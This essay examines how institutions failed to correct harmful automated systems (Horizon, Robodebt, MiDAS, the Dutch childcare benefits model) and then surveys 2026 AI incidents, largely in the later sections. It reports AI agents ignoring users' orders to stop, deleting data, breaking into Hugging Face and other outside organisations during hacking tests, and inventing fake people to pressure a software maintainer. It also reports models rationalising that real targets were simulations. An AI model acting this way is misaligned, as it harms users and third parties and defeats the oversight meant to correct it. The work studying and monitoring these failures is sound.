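Experiments can show people missing a machine's mistakes, but they are too short to show how long an institution would leave those mistakes uncorrected. The best evidence on that comes from four scandals that judges, auditors and public inquiries later examined in detail: Horizon in Britain, Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan, and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In each one, a public body relied on software that helped it treat innocent people as thieves, fraudsters or debtors.

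Only the Dutch scandal involved a learned system. The other three programs followed fixed rules that people had written, so an engineer with access could have traced a wrong result to its cause. Those three cases show how institutions respond to errors, but not how much harder errors would be to find in an opaque system.

### Horizon

Independent subpostmasters run most British post offices. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software from the Japanese company Fujitsu, in their branches. Horizon recorded every transaction and calculated how much cash a branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office told the subpostmaster to pay the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

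Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, reported some shortfalls of money that had never existed. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, recorded a transfer of £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen froze, she pressed Enter again, and Horizon counted the transfer four times, which created an apparent shortfall of £24,000. Fujitsu then searched its records and found 112 similar cases over five years.

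Horizon's problems first appeared in a 1999 trial in working branches, when some accounts failed to balance. The Post Office still accepted the software after the supplier promised improvements. From then on, thousands of subpostmasters in effect tested it every time they counted their cash. But the Post Office usually attributed unexplained shortfalls to dishonesty or carelessness rather than investigating them as possible software errors, so errors led to prosecutions instead of repairs.

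Courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* puts the total wrongfully prosecuted at about 1,000. Some went to prison, others lost their homes, and at least seven people killed themselves, as Hyde (2026) recounts in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*. The subpostmasters took the blame for the software, which made them what Elish calls "moral crumple zones".

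Alan Bates, a subpostmaster in Wales, reported unexplained shortfalls in 2000 and lost his branch in 2003. The magazine Computer Weekly told the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. In 2013 Second Sight, a firm of investigators hired by the Post Office, reported that two software faults had affected 76 branches, though it had found no system-wide problem. Bates and 554 others sued. In December 2019 a High Court judge concluded that software errors could have caused shortfalls in branch accounts, according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (Bentham's Gaze). The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024 after a television drama had made Bates famous.

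In *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report*, Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, attributed the harm to "misplaced reliance" on Horizon's accuracy. But he also found that some senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make mistakes. Putting things right has taken years more. In April 2026 Hyde described the compensation process as still slow and adversarial. Police said in late November that their criminal investigation was focusing on 15 suspects, according to reports collected on NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

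### The presumption that computers work correctly

English law made these convictions easier to get. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a document produced by a computer had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing this rule in 1997, and Parliament did so in 1999. Since 2000 courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. If a defendant can show that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecution must prove that it was working, as the Ministry of Justice explains in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

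The Post Office had lobbied for the change in the law on computer evidence in its response to the Law Commission, according to Solicitors Journal, and began prosecuting people on Horizon evidence in the year it took effect. The lawyer Stephen Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, told the Ministry of Justice that the Law Commission had based its recommendation on breath-testing devices. Such devices are far simpler than Horizon's network of thousands of branch computers. A subpostmaster could tell the court that Horizon was wrong, but the error records that might have proved it belonged to Fujitsu and the Post Office. The briefing note *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly* (2022) objects to placing this burden of proof on people who challenge computer evidence.

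The presumption still stands. The ministry asked for evidence on it in early 2025 but had announced no reform by March 2026, when the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti proposed abolishing it. Her amendment would have required courts to be reasonably satisfied that disputed computer evidence was reliable. She withdrew it because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, as Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows. In May the committee that writes those rules approved a draft for ministers to discuss with interested peers. According to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda*, the draft was meant to encourage compliance with existing conditions for admitting evidence, which is a much smaller change than abolishing the presumption. The next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, took effect in October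 and did not include the draft.

There is a reasonable case for some such presumption, because text messages, speed cameras and bank records appear in very many trials. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* warn of "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove in every trial that a computer was working. The ministry has suggested that any change to the rule cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of AI, and leave out photographs, messages and breathalyser readings. In the Lords debate, the Conservative peer James Arbuthnot noted that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

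The old section 69 test of whether a computer was operating properly might not help much with learned systems either. When the benefits agency's model rejects a poor person's application because she applied on paper, the computer is operating properly, in that it has done every multiplication correctly and returned the answer its parameters produce. A defendant needs to know how often the model is wrong about people like her, which is closer to the question of reliability in Chakrabarti's amendment.

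### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme checked the income that benefit recipients reported against their tax records. Recipients reported income every fortnight, but the tax office had annual totals, so the program divided each total by 26 and assumed the person had earned that amount every fortnight.

Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and correctly reports no income while on benefits for the other half. The program averages her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, it calculates that she was overpaid A$425 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on benefits. She owes nothing, but she gets a letter about a debt of A$5,525 and has to find old payslips to disprove it.

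Before Robodebt began in July 2015, officials sometimes averaged incomes, but they also gathered information from employers. Under Robodebt, they largely stopped doing so and left recipients to show that the average was wrong. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, concluded in 2017 that the department should have tested the scheme more rigorously with recipients and staff and introduced it more gradually. But better testing was hardly necessary to find the main fault, because government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme started, that averaging was not a lawful basis for such debts. The scheme's inconsistency with social security law was known "from its inception", according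 to Schneider's account of the inquiry's findings in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined checks that might have stopped the scheme but did not or could not, including lawyers, the Ombudsman and the tribunal that hears benefit appeals. From 2017, tribunal members ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. These decisions were unpublished and did not bind the department in other cases. The department continued averaging and did not appeal, though an appeal might have led to a binding ruling. Journalists had been reporting false debts since the end of 2016.

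The practice ended only after a Federal Court case. In November 2019 the government conceded that a debt it had claimed from a recipient, Deanna Amato, was invalid, and it stopped raising debts from averages alone. The Daily Aus' *Crude and cruel* (2023) reports that the head of the royal commission accused officials of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's illegality. Coade (2023), in *Government's 'anti-welfare' robodebt scheme rooted in wicked issues over frank advice*, links the failure to civil servants' reluctance to tell ministers what they did not want to hear.

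### MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which cost $47 million, to decide whether people had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. A federal appeals court described how MiDAS worked in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). Like Robodebt, it averaged income, spreading a quarter's earnings over the weeks in that quarter. It sent suspects a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used, and if they did not answer within ten days it could find them guilty of fraud. The penalty was four times the overpayment, which also had to be repaid, so someone wrongly accused of taking $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest.

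Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the system recorded 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. A state review of some of them found that 93% were wrong. That figure covers only cases the computer decided, as the Associated Press (2017) notes, so it is too high for the system's whole output. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the agency reported reversing 47.5% of the cases it had reviewed that year, out of about 28,000 from the same period. If that rate held for all 28,000, about 13,300 people would be added to the roughly 20,000 already known to have been falsely accused.

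Any tests the agency ran before launch did not prevent a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without the information it needed. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes the fault, which emerged from records obtained by the Detroit Free Press. Once the system was running, checking ten of its decisions by hand would have revealed about nine mistakes on average, so finding the problem did not require the hundreds of thousands of tests needed to detect very rare errors.

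When people knew that Michigan's automated unemployment system had accused them of fraud, their appeals gave the agency feedback on its accuracy. *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (FOX 17, 2016) reports that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015. *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (Open Minds, 2017) reports that judges upheld only 8% of the fraud findings that people appealed, and that the agency failed to notify many people properly in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time. The 8% figure did not establish the overall error rate, because people who appeal are more likely to be innocent than people who don't, but it should have prompted a check.

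Claimants' lawyers sued in April 2015, while local journalists were investigating. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone that August, and said in the autumn that employees would double-check its findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). The state auditor's two critical reports helped establish what had happened, but they came out in 2016, after the agency had stopped the fully automated decisions.

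### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit to about 583,000 households, according to the privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. From 2013 the tax authority used a system trained on past applications to estimate which applications were likely to contain mistakes, and officials examined the ones with the highest risk scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) identifies the applicant's nationality as one of the factors the system used, and non-Dutch applicants got higher scores.

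Such a system can produce data that seem to confirm its own bias. Suppose that 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and that 100 in each group have made a mistake. If officials check 100 Dutch and 500 foreign applications at random, they will find about ten Dutch mistakes and 50 foreign ones. A model that learns from those totals, without allowing for the number of checks, will rate foreign parents as five times as risky and flag even more of their applications for officials to check. Amnesty calls this kind of feedback a "discriminatory loop".

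Human oversight did little to correct the problem. An official had to review each application the model selected, but was given no reason for its high score. The tax authority could have tested the model by comparing how often it selected Dutch and foreign parents whose applications turned out to be correct. Reviewing files one at a time could not reveal a difference between the two groups.

Tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud and told to repay thousands of euros, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The model was only one cause, and many of these parents would still have suffered with ordinary software or none. Officials also investigated whole childcare agencies on suspicion of organised fraud, and courts let the authority reclaim a full year's benefit over a small mistake. BTW Media reports that a parliamentary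 inquiry in 2024 blamed all three branches of the state.

A childminding agency in Eindhoven complained that an official was keeping records on parents with dual nationality. A daycare centre in Almere noticed that half its parents had lost their benefit and that almost all of them had foreign backgrounds. Dutch News (2019) reports that these complaints led to the privacy regulator's investigation. A lawyer inside the tax authority had warned in a March 2017 memo that it had acted unlawfully towards parents at one agency and should compensate them. The National Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion that August. Managers did not act on the memo, and reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, with persistent members of parliament, eventually exposed the scale of the problem.

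The Dutch tax authority stopped using nationality in the model in October 2018. A year later the country's highest administrative court abandoned its all-or-nothing approach to repayments, and in January 2021 the government resigned. The tax authority had also been slow to make simple corrections. It should have deleted its data on dual nationality in January 2014, but still held it for 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*.

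### Time to correction

The table counts each error as stopped when the institution ended the practice that did most of the harm. Compensation took longer in every case.

| System | Kind of software | How long the harm went on | Time from first known warning | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Fixed rules | About 15 years of convictions (2000–2015) | About 15 years. A court ruled against Horizon after 19 | Subpostmasters, journalists and outside investigators, then the High Court |
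| Robodebt | Fixed rules | 4 years 4 months (July 2015 to November 2019) | About 5 years, because lawyers warned before it began | A Federal Court case |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | 1 year 10 months (October 2013 to August 2015) | Less than 1 year 10 months | Appeals, a lawsuit and press reports |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Learned risk model, alongside decisions by officials | More than 6 years (2013 to October 2019) | About 2 years 7 months from the lawyer's memo | An ombudsman, journalists, members of parliament and a court ruling |

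In all four cases the pressure to stop came mainly from outside. People know about these cases because they became scandals, so their durations are not typical. If 1,000 public systems had serious faults, and clerks fixed 990 of them within a month while ten lasted five years, the average fault would last less than seven weeks. Someone who studied only the ten scandals would conclude that the average was five years.

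The sample also leaves out errors that nobody has found, which may include the longest-lasting ones. The four cases therefore show that a public body can leave a serious error in place for years, but they can't show how often that happens.

### Misplaced trust or deliberate inaction

People who worry about gradual loss of control can point out that these institutions had plenty of information and misread it. The institutions took shortfalls as signs of theft and unanswered questionnaires as signs of guilt, so every mistake seemed to confirm that the software was catching offenders.

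Opacity would probably make such mistakes harder to expose. Fujitsu could find the other Dalmellington cases because its engineers knew what a repeated transfer looked like in the records. A Robodebt victim could show that the program was wrong with her payslips and a calculator, but a claimant denied benefits because of the agency's model would have no calculation to check. People are also more likely to fight a criminal charge or a demand for thousands of dollars than a denial of benefits, so the model's errors could last longer.

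Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that the outside checks eventually worked. Courts, journalists and legislatures forced governments to abandon practices they had defended for years, and Michigan took fraud decisions away from the computer in less than two years. Australia stopped raising debts from averaged income, and its benefits system did not collapse. None of the four cases comes close to a permanent loss of control. The harm to victims who could not get their homes or health back was irreversible, but the institutions that caused it could still change course.

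These cases are also weaker evidence of automation bias because officials often knew about the faults. Australian officials had legal advice, and the Dutch tax authority had its lawyer's memo. They would have learned little from more testing about the illegality that their own lawyers had not already told them. This fits the view that unaccountable people are the main danger, since managers kept running systems that raised money or protected their organisation's reputation.

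Misplaced trust still mattered, because many people who could have stopped the harm did not know what the officials knew. Judges and juries believed Horizon, partly because the law presumed that computers worked correctly unless there was evidence otherwise. Their trust made it easier for the Post Office to deny faults that its own officials knew about.

Errors in learned systems could be harder to expose in one way and easier in another. In the earlier cases, campaigners and judges relied heavily on insiders' records of problems, such as error logs and legal advice. If nobody at the benefits agency knows why its model refuses people, there may be no such record to leak. But an auditor with access to the model could test it on old claims in bulk, whereas investigators spent years piecing together what had happened in individual post offices. That would help only if the law gave the auditor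 access and someone could still decide the claims by hand, as Michigan's staff could when they reviewed its fraud cases.

Stopping one system also doesn't guarantee that an institution will treat the next one differently. In 2022 the Dutch privacy regulator fined the finance ministry €3.7 million over a separate blacklist covering 270,000 people (Dutch News, *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist*). In 2024 the regulator warned that government agencies were still widely using discriminatory algorithms and that "very little has changed" (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*). In May 2026 NL Times reported that a commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling, more than five years after the scandal brought down a government.

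## What AI systems in use have done so far

Institutions have used modern AI widely for only a few years, and Horizon and similar scandals took years to come to light, so the record is short. But it already contains failures of the kinds researchers predicted. Lawyers and consultants have put their names to material that AI made up and they did not check. Hospitals have relied on a model that missed two thirds of sepsis cases. AI agents have ignored their users' instructions, and some have broken into the systems of companies unrelated to their task. In most known cases, people noticed and regained control within hours, days or months. Nobody has confirmed a case in which an institution gradually lost control of an AI system and could not regain it.

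### False citations in courts and government reports

Court records contain the clearest civilian evidence of over-reliance on AI. Language models can produce correctly formatted citations to cases that don't exist. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. They represented a passenger suing the airline Avianca, whose lawyers had looked for the cases and could not find them. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found that someone had relied on material invented by AI. By November 2025 it listed more than 500 rulings.

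Courts have made the same mistake. In 2025 two US federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. Both judges said that a staff member had used AI to help draft the ruling, and that the draft had gone out before the usual checks.

In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a report it had bought from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report examined software that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss appointments or break other rules. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a nonexistent book by a colleague. He then found about 20 errors, including an invented quotation from the court case that ended Robodebt. Deloitte acknowledged using a language model, corrected the report in October and repaid part of its fee.

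The corrected version kept 127 of the original 141 references. If the other 14 were all false, someone who looked up 20 of the original references at random would have had about a 90% chance of finding at least one false one. Neither Deloitte nor the department seems to have made such a check before publication.

Courts are unusually good at exposing such errors because each side pays lawyers to look for mistakes in the other's documents, and the lawyers can easily check whether a cited case exists. At the benefits agency, a claimant usually has no lawyer, and a caseworker cannot simply look up whether the claimant is too ill to work. Charlotin's database therefore records mistakes caught where they are relatively easy to find, and provides little evidence of how many remain in places where nobody is paid to look.

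### The strike on a school in Minab

Over-reliance on AI may also have contributed to a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in the city of Minab during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In that war, Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blamed the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

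Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault in the strike. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported in June. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so no official account had established what part AI played.

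These statements could all be true. Software can work as designed and still pass on an out-of-date record, and a person can make the final decision without having time to check the record. If checking a target took an hour, checking 1,000 targets a day would require about 42 people working around the clock. Investigators would need to establish how old the intelligence was, who saw the warnings, and how long the people who approved the strike spent on it. Until such findings are public, Minab remains a possible but unconfirmed case of failed human oversight.

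### What users report

Most failures never appear in court cases or the news. The Loss of Control Observatory looks for them in posts on the social network X. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, runs it with funding from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models.

*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes a search for "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers or users did not intend, and for milder behaviour that might lead to it. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, software collected 3,391,950 posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them, and a stronger one scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. A score of 5 required a screenshot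 or transcript in which scheming, or something close to it, was a more likely explanation than an ordinary mistake. In total, 895 posts scored at least 5, and removing duplicates left 698 incidents.

To test the scoring, Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the stronger model's scores for 52 posts with those of two human experts. The model's scores matched the experts' joint verdict slightly more closely than the two experts' scores matched each other. That supports the scoring, but some of the screenshots could still be fake or misleading.

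Nearly three quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, and only one scored 8. In that case, a volunteer who maintains Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, had rejected an AI agent's code. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. In other incidents:

- An agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop.
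- A coding agent deleted a system that held two and a half years of students' work.
- An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 worth to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that.
- A coding agent inside Amazon's cloud computing business deleted and rebuilt part of a live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that most of the harm was minor or easy to repair. They also acknowledge that many of the most damaging incidents may have happened because the agent misunderstood an instruction or failed to foresee what its action would do. Backups and narrower permissions protect a company from such mistakes, but an agent that hides what it is doing also calls for better monitoring and training.

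The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the first screening rose only 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject is unlikely to explain the whole rise. But companies also released several new agents during those months. If people used agents three times as much and were 60% more likely to post a good screenshot when something went wrong, the count would rise 4.8-fold even if the agents behaved the same as before.

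The Observatory later recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, and more than 1,600 for the year to date, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). In one case, an Australian's personal agent removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class so that its user could have the place. *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns*, an automated summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, describes July as a record. Yet the July figure is close to the 319 incidents from February and March. Unless the Observatory changed its method, the count must have fallen by about half in the spring before recovering, which does not look like steady growth.

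### Why the counts say little about institutions

The Observatory cannot calculate how often agents misbehave, because it does not know how many times people used them without incident. If 319 incidents came from a million uses in a month, agents misbehaved about once in 3,100 uses, but if they came from a billion, it was about once in three million. The real rate is higher than such a calculation would give, because many people who see an incident never post about it.

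The people who post are also unusual. Eastern Eye reports that software developers using AI at work posted most of the 2026 cases. A developer who loses a database notices at once, understands roughly what happened and can share a screenshot. A caseworker at the benefits agency would probably lose her job for posting a claimant's file on X, and if she had stopped reading the files, she would not have noticed anything to post. An agency could therefore wrongly refuse 30,000 people a year without the Observatory recording any incidents.

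Other databases have different gaps. Many rely on news reports, which are skewed towards dramatic stories, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that one of the best known, the AI Incident Database, contained only a small fraction of their cases. The OECD's database entered their whole study, which counted 698 incidents over five months, as a single incident titled *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026). Its software labelled most of the news articles about the study as reports of actual harm, but one as a report of possible future harm.

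Laws that require incident reports could help, but they mostly apply to the developers of the most advanced models. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that models anyone can download and the agents people build with them urgently need independent reporting too. By early 2026, people had deployed hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and many of the agents supported financial and business work. An institution that runs a downloaded model on its own computers may be the only one able to notice that the model has gone wrong.

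### Agents that attacked real systems during tests

The most serious known cases of AI agents exceeding their limits happened in mid-2026, while companies and a government institute were testing how well the agents could hack. These tests help developers decide what safeguards a model needs. To measure a model's full ability, testers often switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The agents are supposed to attack only simulated targets.

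#### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of the first case to become public. In May, agents that OpenAI was training began to exchange messages and reach the internet without authorisation. An internal team saw some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out a service they were using. The leaders who handled the outage repaired the service and restarted the tests because they didn't know about the messages or understand what they meant.

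Within days the agents had regained internet access and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test questions. They carried out about 17,600 actions there over four and a half days, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, partly with its own AI defences, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, 68 days after the first unauthorised message.

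The agents copied some private data but gained nothing by it and did not affect OpenAI's customers. Many already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the test would reject it. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the break-in came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

This case shows both active and passive loss of control on a small scale. The agents did things nobody wanted, and people who had seen an early sign restarted the system without recognising the danger. OpenAI knows far more about AI than almost any institution that buys it, yet its staff saw the first signs in May and missed their significance until July. A benefits agency with 20 reviewers and no engineers would probably do worse. However, OpenAI took weeks to find and stop the problem, while the Post Office took most of two decades.

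#### Anthropic's review of old tests

After Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. IST reports that Anthropic found six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. In one run, the model's written reasoning described its planned action as wrong if the target was real. The model then concluded that the target was part of the exercise and went ahead.

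Nobody noticed the six runs at the time. They were among 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have had only a 4% chance of seeing one. Anthropic could find them because it had kept complete records and, after July, knew what to look for. An institution could not do the same search if it deleted its agents' logs or if its supplier held them instead.

#### The AI Security Institute

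AISI's own tests produced the case that IST considers most worrying. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models to solve a hacking exercise. In ten attempts, agents went beyond the exercise and took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions had caused real harm.

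Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

These conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise appear impossible to solve as AISI intended. But agents in other runs had all the information they needed and still went beyond the exercise.

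The behaviour began on 25 July. Nobody was watching the agents as they worked, and AISI discovered it on 28 July only because its general security software flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on an attentive person rather than a technical barrier. It also admits that it once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and did not reconsider soon enough as the models improved. An institution could easily make the same mistake with a claims model that its supplier upgrades every year.

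### What the testers changed

AISI publicly reported the incident a week after discovering it. It began to limit internet access, build monitoring that can block an agent's actions as they happen, and search its past tests for similar behaviour. In October, AISI (2026) said these changes follow the principle that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This principle is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, since it relies on controls outside the model.

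AISI also investigated why the models had acted as they did. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the original exercise. It often concluded, for bad reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A reviewer who reads such a model's reasoning could therefore find a reassuring explanation for a harmful action, as the benefits agency's reviewers might in a fluent summary of a claim.

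In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

OpenAI isolated the model that had led the break-in, delayed some of its training, restricted internet access further and put much more computing power into monitoring. By late September it had paused training of its most capable models for a second time. OpenAI and Anthropic were by then examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour, according to an Axios report cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a technology newsletter. The figure suggests that the published cases are a small part of the companies' records, although it could include trivial episodes as well as break-ins.

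The speed of these changes supports the view that institutions learn from failures. But AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic employ specialists to find such behaviour, and each learned partly from the others' disclosures. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026), published on 3 December, argues that laboratories have moved quickly to contain their agents while the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind.

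### How severe the failures have been

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues saw no immediate risk of loss of control, by which they meant a loss that is extremely costly or impossible to reverse. The summer's incidents do not meet that definition, because people stopped the agents with ordinary security measures. But they weaken the grounds for reassurance, because agents proved able to break into real companies and sometimes did so without being asked. Testers had given some of them the opportunity.

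The review of 19 studies of active loss of control relied mostly on artificial experiments. The 2026 incidents add evidence involving real targets, although the missing safeguards still made the conditions unusual.

IST rates the three sets of incidents Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control warnings, which runs from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). It chose Level 2 because the agents had moved from test environments into real systems and because several warning signs pointed to the same problem, the unauthorised acquisition of resources.

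| Case | What went wrong | What exposed it | Whether people regained control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's first sepsis model | Unreliable output | A study by outside researchers, three years after release | Slowly. More than 100 organisations still used it four years after the study |
| Deloitte's report | Over-reliance on unreliable output | An academic who knew the subject | Yes, in about three months |
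| Minab strike | Not officially established | The deaths | The deaths are irreversible, and the findings are unpublished |
| Incidents in the Observatory | Agents acted against users' wishes | Users | Usually, though some lost data permanently |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Agents exceeded their limits | Security alerts at both companies | Yes, about ten weeks after the first unauthorised message |
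| Anthropic's six test runs | Agents exceeded their limits | A search of old records | The runs were over before anyone noticed |
| AISI's ten test runs | Agents exceeded their limits | An alert about outgoing data | Yes, within about an hour of the alert |

The confirmed civilian cases are deviations on the scale that Stix and colleagues proposed. None is known to have caused close to $1.4 billion in damage, and people could contain all of them, though hospitals were slow to replace the sepsis model. Minab is harder to place because a dollar threshold is a poor measure of such terrible and permanent harm, and because nobody has established that AI caused it. Even if AI did, American forces could presumably have stopped using the system the next day.

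The sepsis model is the least dramatic case in the table and the closest to passive loss of control, since most patients it failed had no way of knowing that it had. Doctors could still diagnose sepsis without the model, so this was not a loss of control.

### What a slow failure would look like

People discovered the break-ins because they left obvious signs, such as an intruder on a server, but a slow failure might leave none. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in fields including AI safety, cybersecurity and intelligence about how outsiders might detect a loss of control. In one of their two scenarios, an agent escapes and gathers resources. In the other, an institution legitimately deploys an agent, which gradually goes beyond the role people think it has.

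Bollinger and colleagues consider the second scenario more urgent because AI already has the abilities it requires. As the agent proves useful, staff read its output less critically, lose track of what it has done, and hand over authority they never meant to give up, so the agent doesn't have to evade anyone. To detect this, investigators would have to study how people respond to the agent as well as what it does. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking at purchasing records, budgets and regulatory filings. They rate these as easy to obtain but only moderately informative, and they could not test the idea on a real case because nobody has confirmed one.

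At the benefits agency, such records would show the number of caseworkers falling from 455 to 20, the training budget shrinking and the supplier's contract being renewed without a rival bid, just as they would after a successful reform.

The agency's own statistics could be just as ambiguous. Suppose the reviewers read 110,000 files chosen at random in the first year, and the model has wrongly refused 3,300 of those claimants. The reviewers catch half of the mistakes, so they overturn 1,650 decisions. By the fourth year they barely read the files. The sample again contains 3,300 mistakes, but they catch only one in 20, so they overturn 165. The agency could truthfully state in its annual report that corrections had fallen by 90%.

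If the model had improved and wrongly refused only 330 of those claimants, reviewers who still caught half of the errors would also overturn 165 decisions. A fall in appeals would not show which had happened either, because claimants might have stopped making mistakes in their forms or given up on complaining. To tell whether the model had improved or the reviewers had become less careful, the agency would need someone to decide a sample of claims without seeing the model's answers. Neither the Observatory nor the OECD's database would show whether the agency had done this.

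## Whether failures stay local and reliance can be reversed

One benefits agency can wrongly refuse 30,000 people a year and still recover. People would lose control permanently only if many institutions failed and could not give up the systems responsible. Researchers have measured how often different AI models make the same mistakes. The best evidence on giving up systems comes from 2026, when the US government twice forced users to stop using Anthropic's models.

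### Ten agencies and one model

Suppose ten regional agencies apply the same law, and each receives a claim from a widow who has just moved house. Each agency's system has a 1% chance of getting such a claim wrong. If the systems are different and their errors are unrelated, the probability that all ten are wrong is 0.01<sup>10</sup>, or one in 100 billion billion. If the agencies share one model, their failures are correlated, and the probability that all ten are wrong is 1%.

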